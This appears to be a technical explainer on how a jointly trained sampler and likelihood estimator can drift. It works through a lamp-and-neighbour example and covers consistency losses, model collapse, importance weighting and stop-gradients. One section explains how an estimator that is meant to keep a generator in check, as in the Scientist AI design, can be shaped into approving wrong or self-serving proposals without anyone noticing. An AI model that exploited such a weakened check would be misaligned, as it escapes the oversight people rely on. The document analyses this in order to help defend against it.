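# Separating data and objectives to prevent drift between jointly trained samplers and likelihood estimators

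## What are the sampler and the likelihood estimator, and when does training them together go wrong?

Some AI systems explain what they observe using two neural networks trained together. The sampler proposes hypotheses that could explain an observation, and the likelihood estimator (or estimator) computes how probable the observation would be if each hypothesis were true. Researchers have used such pairs to learn grammars, model images and speed up scientific inference. Scientist AI, a proposal for safer AI from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses a similar division of labour. Because each network learns partly from the other, the two can come to agree closely while both are wrong about the world.

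To limit drift, designers can train the estimator only on real-world data, block the training signal that passes between the two networks, update them at different speeds, freeze one while the other learns, or test them on cases with trusted answers. An example small enough to work out by hand helps show what each remedy does.

### A lamp and a neighbour

Suppose an onlooker wants to know whether a neighbour is at home but can see only whether her lamp is on. "She is at home" is a hypothesis, a claim about something the onlooker cannot see directly. Let h = 1 if she is at home and h = 0 if she is away, and let x = 1 if the lamp is on and x = 0 if it is off. She spends half her evenings at home, so the onlooker's prior, the probability they give h = 1 before looking at the window, is 0.5.

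When she is at home, the lamp is on 90% of the time. When she is away, a timer lights it on 30% of evenings. These two figures are likelihoods: p(x=1|h=1) = 0.9 and p(x=1|h=0) = 0.3. A likelihood is the probability of an observation given a hypothesis. The onlooker wants the posterior, which is the probability that she is at home given the state of the lamp.

Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of these products. With the lamp on, the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for "at home" and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for "away". Their sum, 0.6, is the share of all evenings on which the lamp is on, so the posterior for "at home" is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. With the lamp off, the products are 0.05 and 0.35, and the posterior for "at home" is 0.125.

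The same rule applies to whole scientific theories. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper that set out Scientist AI, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) weight each theory by its likelihood times its prior, and the prior shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. But nobody can add up these products over every possible theory, or even over every way of parsing a long sentence. The traditional workaround is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a long random walk through the hypotheses that visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk has to start again for every new observation.

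Amortized inference replaces the repeated walks with a single round of training. A network learns the mapping from observations to posteriors, then computes the posterior for each new observation in one quick step. In *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) say that this reduces inference time from hours to a few seconds once the network is trained.

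### Why developers train the two networks together

The sampler is an amortized network of this kind, written q(h|x). Given a lit lamp, a good sampler outputs "at home" in three out of four draws. The sampler can be a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which assembles an object step by step and learns to produce each object with probability proportional to a reward. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the reward is prior times likelihood, the trained network draws from the posterior.

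Training the sampler requires a likelihood. For the lamp, two numbers are enough to specify it, but nobody can write down the likelihood for English sentences or photographs, so a second network has to learn it. To estimate p(x|h), that network needs pairs of h and x, but the observed data contain only x. The onlooker's logbook, for example, records the lamp every evening but not whether the neighbour was in. The sampler supplies the missing values of h.

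*GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* (Hu, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) introduces GFlowNet-EM, a method that makes the loop explicit by alternating between two steps. The observations are sentences and the hypotheses are parse trees. In the E-step, the sampler draws a tree for a real sentence, and a training update moves the sampler's probabilities towards prior times likelihood, as computed by the current grammar model. In the M-step, the sampler draws a tree again, and an update to the grammar model raises the joint probability of that tree and the sentence. Every M-step changes the sampler's reward, so the distribution the sampler is trained to match keeps changing.

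The loop can work well. Hu and colleagues used it to fit a grammar in which a rule's probability depends on its context. Drawing parse trees from this grammar's exact posterior takes too much computation to be practical, so they needed a learned sampler. On held-out sentences, the grammar's negative log-likelihood per word (lower is better) was at most 5.46, compared with 5.61 for a simpler grammar fitted by exact summation over all trees.

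The risk in joint training arises when h is absent from the records. In simulation-based science, a program picks a parameter, generates data from it and keeps both, so the column for h is complete. Schmitt and colleagues describe a standard joint loss for that case, which adds a term for the posterior network to a term for the likelihood network. Each term compares its network with true pairs, so neither network has to rely on the other.

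### Many estimators fit the same logbook

An estimator gives the lamp a probability a of being on when the neighbour is at home and b when she is away. With the prior fixed at 0.5, it predicts that the lamp is on for a share m = (a + b)/2 of evenings. The standard measure of fit is the average log-probability of the record. For a long logbook, this is 0.6 log m + 0.4 log(1 − m), which peaks at m = 0.6. It depends on a and b only through their average, so every pair with a + b = 1.2 fits the observations equally well, and no pair fits better.

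| Estimator (a / b) | Predicted share of lit evenings | Matching posterior for "at home", lamp on | Matching posterior for "at home", lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.3 (true) | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 (h means nothing) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 / 0.9 (labels swapped) | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0.99 / 0.21 (overconfident) | 0.6 | 0.825 | 0.0125 |

At 0.6/0.6, the lamp carries no information about the neighbour, so the posterior always equals the prior. The swapped estimator has learned the right structure with the labels reversed, which is a serious error only if somebody reads h = 1 as "at home" rather than as an anonymous category. The overconfident estimator looks almost right, but when the lamp is off it gives a one in eighty chance that she is at home, when the true chance is one in eight.

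One way to look for the error is to compare the two networks. Bayes' rule can be rearranged as p(x) = prior × likelihood / posterior. Since p(x) does not depend on the hypothesis h, the ratio on the right must be the same for every hypothesis. Schmitt and colleagues use the variance of the logarithm of this ratio across hypotheses as a training loss, which is zero when the posterior network and the likelihood are consistent with each other.

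The true, meaningless and swapped estimators all pass this consistency check exactly when paired with their matching samplers. For a lit lamp, the true estimator gives 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 for "at home" and 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 for "away". The meaningless one gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for both, and the swapped one gives 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 and 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. For a dark lamp, every ratio is 0.4. These constants also match the real frequencies in the logbook. The check measures only whether the two networks agree. The true estimator would fail it if paired with a sampler that tosses a fair coin, because the ratios for a lit lamp would then be 0.9 and 0.3.

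*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) states the general result. If the likelihood is known, only the true posterior minimizes a consistency loss of this kind. If the posterior is known, only the true likelihood does. In the lamp example, posteriors of 0.75 and 0.125 are compatible only with 0.9/0.3. When both are learned approximations, any posterior and likelihood that are consistent with each other minimize the loss. The paper's example is a posterior equal to the prior together with a flat likelihood, which is the general form of the 0.6/0.6 case. The consistency check alone would also accept 0.8/0.8. Ruling that out requires the logbook, which shows that the lamp is not on 80% of the time.

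They conclude that a consistency loss needs to be combined with another loss, such as one that rewards assigning high probability to known pairs of parameters and data. In their experiments with a learned likelihood network, adding the consistency loss to such a loss made inference clearly more robust, though the posterior was more biased than with a known likelihood.

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) gives good reason to doubt that the trouble comes from crude approximations and would vanish with a better sampler. Wang, Blei and Cunningham consider 5,000 data points from two well-separated clusters and a flexible model that also has two clusters, so the model can be exactly right. Two different parameter settings reach the maximum likelihood. In one, the fitted clusters are the real ones. In the other, both fitted clusters equal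 the whole data distribution, so knowing which cluster a point belongs to gives no information about the point. They prove that the posterior equals the prior exactly when the likelihood does not depend on the hidden variable, and the proof assumes exact inference. The ambiguity comes from the combination of model and data. They propose building models in which different hypotheses must yield different predictions, which would exclude 0.6/0.6 but not 0.3/0.9 or 0.99/0.21.

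The lamp example deliberately uses very little data, and richer records rule out more estimators. Suppose the onlooker checks twice each evening, and the two looks are independent given whether the neighbour is in. The true estimator then predicts two lit lamps on 45% of evenings and the 0.6/0.6 estimator predicts them on 36%, so the logbook can be used to tell them apart. The swapped estimator also predicts 45%, so the logbook still can't rule it out. In a real system, how much freedom is left depends on the data and the designer's assumptions about it, and is rarely so easy to calculate.

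### What counts as drift

The estimator drifts when the sampler, rather than the observations, moves it away from the true likelihood. Equally good fits can exist without drift. For example, an estimator that starts at 0.6/0.6 and stays there is wrong but has not drifted. However, all points on the line a + b = 1.2 fit the observations equally well, so the observations do not correct even a small movement along the line caused by the sampler. If the sampler assigns "at home" by coin toss, a single refit can move a correct estimator to 0.6/0.6.

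Drift is easy to confuse with ordinary estimation error and with useful joint learning. Ordinary estimation error comes from short records, limited networks or unfinished training, and it would remain even if the sampler were perfect. The observed share of lit lamps will typically miss 0.6 by about 0.05 with 100 evenings in the logbook, and by about 0.005 with 10,000, but more evenings do not correct a push along the line. In useful joint learning, the sampler also changes the estimator, but it brings the estimator closer to the truth.

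A small experiment by Hu and colleagues shows all three. They generated points from four large clusters, each made up of four smaller ones at known offsets, and trained a model to locate the large clusters. They kept the model and the data the same and varied the method of guessing each point's cluster. The scores are average log-likelihoods per point over twenty random starts, and higher is better.

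- The true cluster positions scored −5.62.
- Exact posteriors led to −5.79.
- A simplified posterior, which treats the large and the small cluster as independent guesses, led to −7.26.
- A GFlowNet sampler led to −5.77.

The shortfall of 0.17 under exact posteriors is ordinary error, since no sampler was involved. The further loss of about 1.5 under the simplified posterior is drift, because poor guesses about the hypotheses left the model with its clusters in the wrong places. The GFlowNet sampler, which learned alongside the model, did as well as exact inference. Results varied widely between starts (the standard deviation for the simplified posterior was 1.12). The experiment shows that the quality of the sampler alone can decide whether joint training works, but a toy problem with sixteen small clusters cannot show how common drift is in large systems.

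### Why a shaped estimator is a safety problem

Drift in a grammar learner produces a worse grammar, but drift matters more when the estimator is there to keep the sampler in check. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe their system as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator". They argue that the generator, which is the system's sampler, may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments without endangering anyone, because its output takes effect only if the estimator approves it. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover.

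The argument depends on the estimator staying neutral throughout training. Suppose the lamp is off and a sampler keeps proposing that the neighbour is at home. An accurate estimator gives a dark lamp a probability of 0.1 if she is in and 0.7 if she is out, which counts against the proposal by a factor of seven. If the estimator has drifted to giving a lit lamp a probability of 0.6 whether she is in or out, it gives a dark lamp 0.4 in both cases, and the proposal is accepted. This can happen without either network having anything like an intention to deceive. An engineer who checked only whether the two networks were consistent with each other would find nothing wrong.

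### Four channels of influence

One component can affect the other through training data, gradients, the timing of updates, and the developer's choice of which models to keep.

The sampler affects the estimator most directly through training data, because it supplies the hypotheses in the estimator's training pairs. Hu and colleagues warn that a sampler that fails to keep up with the changing posterior will bias the M-step and produce degenerate solutions. They measured a mild case in an image experiment, where training the image model on the sampler's greedy choices instead of random draws sped up training but biased the objective. With the smallest set of codes, the negative log-likelihood on test images rose from 74.18 to 76.22; with a middle-sized set, the difference was within the noise. Training the estimator only on observed data addresses this problem, but how much it helps depends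 on where the hypotheses paired with those data come from.

Training algorithms use gradients to determine which way to adjust each parameter. A consistency loss depends on the outputs of both networks, so its gradients normally adjust both. If an accurate estimator doesn't match a poor sampler, the algorithm can reduce the loss by improving the sampler or by making the estimator worse, and it will generally do some of each. A stop-gradient blocks the loss's gradients to one network, so the loss trains only the other.

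Timing matters because a network whose partner has not yet caught up learns from stale or immature output. Schmitt and colleagues call the approximate posterior "spectacularly bad at very early stages" of training and recommend giving the consistency loss no weight at the start. Hu and colleagues updated the grammar model only when the sampler's recent average loss had dropped below a threshold, and in their image experiments they alternated between the two networks, giving each 400 updates at a time. *GFlowNet Foundations* left open how many updates the sampler should get between changes to its target. Two-timescale updates and freezing phases both adjust this timing.

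The developer's selection can cause drift even when the networks exchange no data or gradients. A team that trains twenty pairs and keeps the one with the best consistency score has no reason to prefer 0.9/0.3 to 0.6/0.6, and if the meaningless pair is easier to train, it will win more often. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related danger in the latest version of the Scientist AI design by requiring that the results of deploying one predictor not influence the choice of future ones. Held-out anchors help with selection by giving the developer a measure of error that neither network produced. For the lamp, the anchors could be records from a few dozen evenings on which somebody rang the neighbour's bell and wrote down whether she answered.

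## What does training the estimator only on observed data secure?

Every observation used to train the estimator must be recorded from the world. The sampler may still propose hypotheses, but neither network may add generated observations to the training data. This rule guards against model collapse, which *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes as a degenerative process in which each generation of a model pollutes the training data of the next.

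### Refitting on generated records

Suppose a developer fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to 100 measurements, draws 100 new values from the fitted curve, discards the old ones and fits again. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance by averaging the squared distances from the sample's own mean. These distances are smaller overall than those from the true mean, so the estimate is too low on average. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows that each fit to n samples multiplies the expected variance by (n − 1)/n, which is 0.99 here. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37% of the original. A typical run ends lower, near 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow raise the average.

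Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but it doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability one with this correction, and *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that the expected standard deviation shrinks geometrically. This happens because the random errors multiply. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the starting value, so the variance shrinks in a typical run, while increasingly rare runs with enormous variance keep the average up. In 10,000 simulations of a similar process in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), the share of runs with a variance below 0.05 rose from about 10% after 100 rounds to over 70% after 500.

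The lamp behaves in the same way. Suppose that in each round the estimator learns m, the share of lit evenings, from 100 evenings it generated itself. The expected value of m(1 − m), the variance of a single evening, then also falls by 1% per round. Eventually a batch comes out all lit or all dark, and the estimator generates only that kind of evening from then on. Starting from m = 0.6, 60% of such runs end with the lamp always on and 40% with it always off.

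### Does some real data suffice?

These examples use real data only in the first round. Much of the dispute about model collapse is over what happens when developers keep some of it for later rounds.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so the "real" data here are the original stories, not human writing. Each new model trained on text generated by the previous one. When this text replaced the old training set, the error on held-out stories rose from model to model. When they added it to all the earlier data instead, the error stayed level or fell. The larger training set alone does not explain the difference, since models trained on purely synthetic sets of the same growing size still got worse, though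 more slowly.

They also derived the squared error for linear regression. If each round replaces the data, the error after n rounds is n times that of the first fit. If the data accumulate, round i contributes only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds 1/i² times the first fit's error. The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first fit's error. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times that of the first fit if the data are replaced and 1.55 times if they accumulate.

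For image models trained on photographs of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation merely delays collapse, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation works only under regularity conditions.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They study regression on a mixture of real data and synthetic data that follow a slightly wrong rule. They find that even if only 1% of the training set is synthetic, adding more data at the same proportion eventually stops helping. With plentiful data, the fitted rule lies a fraction p of the way from the true rule to the wrong one, where p is the synthetic share, so a squared error proportional to p² remains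 however much data is added. Giving the synthetic data less weight reduces this error but removes it only if the weight goes to zero.

The two results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues count bounded error as success, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues count any error that more data can't remove as collapse. At 1% synthetic data, this remaining error is one ten-thousandth of the squared error of a model trained only on the wrong rule, so "collapse" is a strong word for it. At 50% synthetic data, it is a quarter.

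Turgeman and Tirer come close to settling the question for Gaussians. In their setup, all data accumulate, and each new batch mixes real records with the current model's output, without labels. For each round, they divide the number of new real records by the total number of records so far. The fitted Gaussian converges to the true one if and only if the sum of these fractions over the rounds grows without limit. Any fixed, nonzero proportion of real data in each batch is enough, and so is a proportion that shrinks to zero slowly enough. With no new real data, the estimate never converges, but its expected variance stays within 2% of the true variance if the process began with 100 real records. When the records were discarded instead, it fell to 37% of the true variance.

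Dohmatob and colleagues find an error floor because their synthetic source stays wrong by a fixed amount. Turgeman and Tirer find convergence because their Gaussian is refitted, so it moves towards the truth and its synthetic output improves. This convergence can still be very slow. Once more than half of each batch is synthetic, the rate falls below the best possible one, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the synthetic share approaches 100%. If earlier data are not kept, more depends on the fresh data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model retrained each round on a mixture with 10% fresh data drifted steadily, and its output spread out as the errors built up.

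When a sampler and an estimator are trained in the same run, training the estimator only on observed data seems to be the sensible choice. The main reason to tolerate a mixture of observed and generated data is that nobody can reliably tell human from machine text on the web. That reason does not apply here, because a developer who trains both networks knows exactly which records were generated and can easily leave them out.

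### The sampler still supplies the hypotheses

Even if every lamp reading in the training set is real, the sampler still fills in h. The usual way to train the estimator on such data is the variational update, which raises log p(x, h), the log of the prior times the likelihood, for each real x and the h drawn for it. The M-step of GFlowNet-EM is an example.

To see what this update maximizes, split the joint probability into log p(x, h) = log p(x) + log p(h|x), where p(h|x) is the posterior implied by the estimator and the prior. Then average over the sampler's draws and subtract the average of log q(h|x), which does not depend on the estimator:

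E_q[log p(x, h) − log q(h|x)] = log p(x) − KL(q(h|x) || p(h|x)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. The estimator can therefore improve its score either by predicting the observations better, which raises log p(x), or by moving its own posterior closer to the sampler's output, which shrinks the KL term. If the sampler is wrong, shrinking the KL term this way moves the estimator towards the sampler's errors.

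Suppose a correct estimator, 0.9/0.3, is paired with a bad sampler that labels each evening by tossing a fair coin. Out of 100 real evenings, 60 are lit and 40 are dark. The sampler labels 30 of the lit evenings "at home" and 30 "away", and splits the dark ones 20 and 20. The lamp is then on for 30 of the 50 evenings under each label, so the refitted estimator is 0.6/0.6.

The fit to the logbook is −0.673 per evening (in natural logarithms) both before and after. But the KL term has fallen from 0.252 to zero, which raises the training objective from −0.925 to −0.673. A developer watching the loss would see a clear improvement even though the estimator has been destroyed.

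Milder errors are harder to spot. Suppose the sampler is slightly underconfident and gives "at home" a probability of 0.7 when the lamp is on and 0.2 when it is off, where the right answers are 0.75 and 0.125. One refit moves the estimator to 0.84/0.36, which implies posteriors of exactly 0.7 and 0.2. The two networks now agree, so they pass the consistency check and further training changes neither. The sampler's temporary error has made the estimator permanently wrong, even though no observation was invented.

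### Importance weights

A standard remedy is to correct the sampler's draws before the estimator learns from them. For each real observation, the sampler draws K hypotheses, and the algorithm weights each one by prior times likelihood divided by the sampler's probability, p(x, h)/q(h|x). It then divides the weights by their sum and trains the estimator on the weighted draws, so hypotheses that the sampler proposes too often count for less.

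With the coin-tossing sampler and a lit lamp, "at home" gets a weight of 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 and "away" gets 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. The coin produces both equally often over many draws, so "at home" gets 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 of the total weight, which is the true posterior. With a dark lamp the weights are 0.1 and 0.7, and "at home" gets 0.125. Refitting with these weights now assigns 45 lit and 5 dark evenings to "at home", and 15 lit and 35 dark ones to "away". The estimator's probability of a lit lamp therefore stays at 0.9 for "at home" and 0.3 for "away", even though the sampler is as bad as before.

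This is exact only in the limit of many draws. With a single draw, the weight is divided by itself and always equals 1, so the weighting has no effect. Two draws leave the posterior for a lit lamp at 0.625 on average, because half the time both tosses agree and there is nothing to reweight.

| Draws per evening (K) | Correct estimator after one refit, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.75 / 0.45 |
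| 10 | 0.883 / 0.322 |
| No limit | 0.9 / 0.3 |

The bias also compounds because each refit computes its weights from the previous refit's estimator. With two draws, the gap between the two likelihoods halves with each refit. If the sampler never improves, the likelihoods converge to 0.6/0.6 for any fixed number of draws, and more draws only slow this down.

Reweighted wake-sleep improves the sampler while training the estimator. In its wake phase, it takes a real observation, draws K hypotheses and trains the estimator on the weighted draws. It can train the sampler on the same weighted draws or in a sleep phase, where it draws a hypothesis from the prior, generates an observation from the estimator and trains the sampler to recover the hypothesis. Only the sampler learns from these generated observations, so the estimator still trains only on observed data. As the sampler approaches the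 posterior, the weights even out and the bias disappears. Until then, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K as K grows.

Importance weights are least reliable when the sampler almost never proposes the right hypothesis. If it suggests "at home" for a dark lamp once in a thousand draws, 99% of batches of ten contain no such draw and give the hypothesis no weight, though its true posterior probability is one in eight. The remaining 1% give it nearly all the weight. This is normal in high dimensions. Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for Me*, used importance weighting with 20 draws for a related purpose, estimating how spread out an image generator's output was. Their effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative, was about 1.3, far below 20. They still considered this useful because an untuned source of draws scored 1.0.

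The weights also cannot correct an estimator that is already wrong, because they are computed from it. When the estimator is at 0.6/0.6, they reproduce its posterior of 0.5, and at 0.3/0.9 they reproduce its swapped labels. With enough draws, the weights stop the sampler from moving the estimator along the line a + b = 1.2, but the estimator stays where it already is on that line.

### Some estimators need invented observations

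So far the estimator has produced probabilities that sum to one over all possible observations. An energy-based model produces only a score f(x) for each observation x, and the energy is minus this score. The probability of x is exp(f(x))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(f) over all possible observations. This lets the designer use almost any network, but Z is usually impossible to compute. Cho (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Machine Learning* that training such a model must lower the energy of the data and also keep the energy of undesirable observations relatively high.

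The need for invented observations follows from the gradient. The log-probability of a real observation is f(x) − log Z. Differentiating log Z gives the sum of exp(f(x'))/Z times the gradient of f(x'), which is an average over the model's own distribution. So

gradient of log p(x) = gradient of f(x) − average of the gradient of f(x') over x' drawn from the model.

An energy-based estimator cannot literally follow the rule of training only on observed data, because estimating its likelihood gradient requires samples from the model. The gradient's first term raises the score of real data. The samples are needed for the second, or negative, term, which lowers the score of points to which the model assigns high probability.

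A learned sampler can supply these samples quickly. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues propose alternating between updating the energy function and updating a GFlowNet that samples from it. The gradient is unbiased if the GFlowNet's loss is zero, meaning that its output distribution equals the model's exactly, but they note that limited capacity and finite training time rule this out in practice. When hypotheses are hidden, the sampler is used both to fill in h for the real observations and to generate complete pairs of x and h for the negative term.

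The lamp example shows the effect of an imperfect sampler. Suppose we ignore the neighbour, and the estimator gives a lit lamp a score of s and a dark one a score of 0. The exact gradient for s is 0.6 minus the estimator's probability of a lit lamp, so it is zero when that probability is correct. With a sampler that produces lit lamps a share r of the time, the gradient becomes 0.6 − r, which doesn't depend on the estimator's probability. If r is stuck at 0.5, the gradient stays at 0.1, so s keeps rising and the estimator's probability of a lit lamp approaches 1. If r is 0.6, the gradient is zero for every value of s, so training stops because the sampler matches the data, even if the estimator does not.

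Grathwohl and colleagues write log Z as the maximum, over all possible samplers, of the average score plus the entropy (a measure of how varied the samples are). A sampler q that falls short of the best one underestimates log Z by KL(q || p), so the estimator in effect maximizes log p(x) + KL(q || p). The KL term has the opposite sign in the variational update, which pulls the estimator towards a bad sampler. This objective instead pushes the estimator away, into regions where the sampler produces no samples to hold the score down.

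To measure the damage, Grathwohl and colleagues trained an image model on handwritten digits as if its likelihood could not be computed, although they could compute it exactly. Higher scores are better.

| Source of samples for the negative term | Log-likelihood of test images |
|---|---|
| None needed (exact maximum likelihood) | −791 |
| Learned sampler, rewarded for variety | −1138 |
| Learned sampler, no reward for variety | −1214 |
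| Persistent contrastive divergence (Markov chains) | −4207 |

The learned samplers did far better than the Markov chains, but the best of them still left the model 347 short of what the same network could achieve. The Markov chains failed as the lamp example would suggest. The samples they produced during training looked like real digits, so an engineer judging by those samples would have approved the estimator. But exact samples from the finished model did not look like real digits, and it was the worst model in the table.

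Other experiments support this. Liu and Wang (2017) found in *Learning Deep Energy Models* that using a learned generator led to realistic images but a model that generalized poorly. When they instead made the negative samples by slightly perturbing real images, the model had good test likelihood but could not generate convincing images. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023) report in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications* that poor negative samples often make training diverge for models that combine a classifier with an energy model, so researchers have to restart from a saved copy. They could not train such a model on speech sounds until they limited the influence of bad samples.

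The closest match to this report's sampler and estimator is a 2022 system by Zhang and colleagues, which trained an energy function and a GFlowNet together. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a working generative model for long binary vectors, such as black-and-white images of digits. So joint training is feasible, but good samples are weak evidence of an accurate likelihood, as the Markov chains showed.

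A designer can avoid the problem by choosing an estimator whose probabilities sum to one by construction, such as a network that predicts a sentence one word at a time, because it has no negative term. This leaves less freedom in designing the network, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile when the estimator is used to constrain the sampler.

### When the sampler chooses where to look

A sampler can also influence which real data are collected. *GFlowNet Foundations* discusses a method by Jain and colleagues for finding useful molecules. A GFlowNet proposes candidates, a laboratory tests them, and a second network learns from the results to predict the outcome for new candidates. The GFlowNet then trains on these predictions. Every result comes from a real experiment, but the GFlowNet's proposals determine which experiments the laboratory runs.

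Whether this biases the estimator depends on which conditional probability it learns. Simulation-based science is a clear comparison because the researcher chooses h. Running the simulator for every plausible h takes a lot of computation, so sequential methods work in rounds and concentrate later runs on the hypotheses that look promising so far.

Sequential neural likelihood uses the simulation runs to learn p(x|h). Choosing some hypotheses more often changes how many examples of each the network is trained on, but not the distribution of x given h. If a researcher simulates the neighbour's evenings and sets h to "at home" in 90% of them, the lamp is still on in 90% of the "at home" runs and 30% of the "away" runs, so the correct likelihood is unchanged.

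Sequential neural posterior estimation learns p(h|x) directly, and here the choice of runs does matter. Of 1,000 runs, 810 have the lamp on and the neighbour at home, and 30 have the lamp on and the neighbour away. A network trained on these runs gives "at home" a probability of 810/840, or 0.96, when it should be 0.75. To correct this, the algorithm has to multiply each hypothesis's probability by its prior, divide by how often the researcher chose that hypothesis, and rescale. The factors are 0.5/0.9 for "at home" and 0.5/0.1 for "away", which restore the answer to 0.75 after rescaling.

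This is a real advantage of likelihoods, but it has two limits. The first is that precision depends on how much data the sampler requests. With 100 "away" runs instead of 500, the typical error in the estimate of 0.3 grows from about 0.02 to about 0.05, and a hypothesis that the sampler never proposes gets no data. If the estimator wrongly gives a hypothesis a low score, the error can therefore persist, because the sampler stops requesting the data that would correct it. Bengio and colleagues point out that the second network in the molecule search depends on the GFlowNet for varied candidates, and suggest rewarding candidates whose predictions are uncertain.

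The second limit is that the sampler may influence the choice of h but not which outcomes are recorded. If the onlooker skips half of the dark evenings because they seem uninformative, the remaining records show the lamp on for 95% of evenings at home and 46% of evenings away. The likelihood learned from these records is wrong even though every entry is true. The same happens if the system's predictions change what people do and therefore what it later observes, for example if the neighbour learns that someone is watching her lamp.

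### What the rule guarantees

Training only on observed data guarantees that the estimator's predicted distribution of observations approaches the real one as records accumulate, provided that the records are independent and unselected, the estimator is flexible enough to represent the truth and produces proper probabilities, and training finds the maximum of log p(x). The plain variational update with a poor sampler does not meet the last condition. With two looks an evening, the logbook contains enough information to distinguish 0.6/0.6 from 0.9/0.3, but if h is filled in by coin flip, the estimator still ends at 0.6/0.6, so training only on real observations does not by itself guarantee even a good fit to them.

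The guarantee does not cover the meaning of h, because the swapped estimator cannot be detected from lamp readings alone, however many there are. Settling what h means requires information about the neighbour herself, either from a few labelled evenings or from an assumption built into the model.

Training the estimator only on observed data also doesn't guarantee accuracy where data are thin. Suppose the neighbour is on holiday on 1% of evenings, when the timer still lights the lamp 30% of the time. A logbook of 300 evenings contains about three holidays. Even if the onlooker knew which three they were, the lamp would have a one in three chance of being off on all of them. Maximum likelihood would then put the probability of a lit lamp during a holiday at zero, so on the next lit evening Bayes' rule would rule out a holiday.

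## What does stopping gradients between the components block?

When a loss that compares the sampler and the estimator is high because the sampler is bad, ordinary training reduces it partly by changing the estimator, even if the estimator's training data excludes generated records. With a stop-gradient, this loss changes only the sampler.

Training software keeps a record, called the computation graph, of every operation that leads from the networks' parameters to the loss. To work out how to change each parameter, it goes backward through the graph from the loss, multiplying derivatives along the way. A stop-gradient is an extra operation in this graph. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes it as keeping gradients from passing back through one branch. The operation returns its input unchanged, so the loss keeps the same value, but the operation's derivative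 is zero, so the software treats everything that feeds into it as a constant.

A joint training loop with a stop-gradient alternates between two steps:

```
sampler step:
    draw several hypotheses h from q(h|x)
    target = stop_gradient(log prior(h) + log p(x|h))
    loss   = variance over h of (target - log q(h|x))
    change the sampler's parameters to reduce the loss

estimator step:
    draw a hypothesis h from q(h|x)
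    loss   = -log p(x|h)
    change the estimator's parameters to reduce the loss
```

In the sampler step, the estimator's output is treated as a fixed target, so no gradient reaches the estimator. In the estimator step, the sampler only supplies h, which it draws from a discrete set. No gradient reaches the sampler because that draw has no derivative.

### Which network moves

Suppose the lamp is on, and the estimator correctly gives this a likelihood of 0.9 under "at home" and 0.3 under "away". The sampler gives each state a probability of 0.5. Prior times likelihood is 0.45 for "at home" and 0.15 for "away". Dividing each by the sampler's probability and taking logs gives ln 0.9 and ln 0.3, which differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. A consistency loss that squares this gap is about 1.21.

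Training can close the gap by moving the sampler to 0.75, which is the right answer, or by flattening the estimator to 0.6/0.6, so that prior times likelihood is 0.3 for both hypotheses and the coin toss is correct under the estimator. If both networks receive the gradient, training does some of each. Suppose each probability is stored as log-odds and training takes small steps at the same rate for all of them. At first, a third of the reduction in the gap comes from the estimator, almost all of it from raising the 0.3. The loss reaches zero with the sampler at 0.68 and the estimator at about 0.89/0.41, so the two networks agree exactly even though both are wrong.

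With a stop-gradient on the estimator, the same loss moves the sampler to 0.75 and leaves the estimator at 0.9/0.3.

This depends on the estimator starting out correct. If it starts at 0.6/0.6, the same training moves a correct sampler from 0.75 down to 0.5. Without the stop-gradient, the correct sampler would have moved the estimator part of the way towards the truth. A stop-gradient therefore blocks useful corrections as well as harmful changes, and the sampler ends up copying the estimator, including any errors.

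The stop-gradient only prevents this loss from directly updating the parameters behind it. Other losses can still change those parameters, and the sampler can still influence those losses.

### Balance losses in GFlowNets

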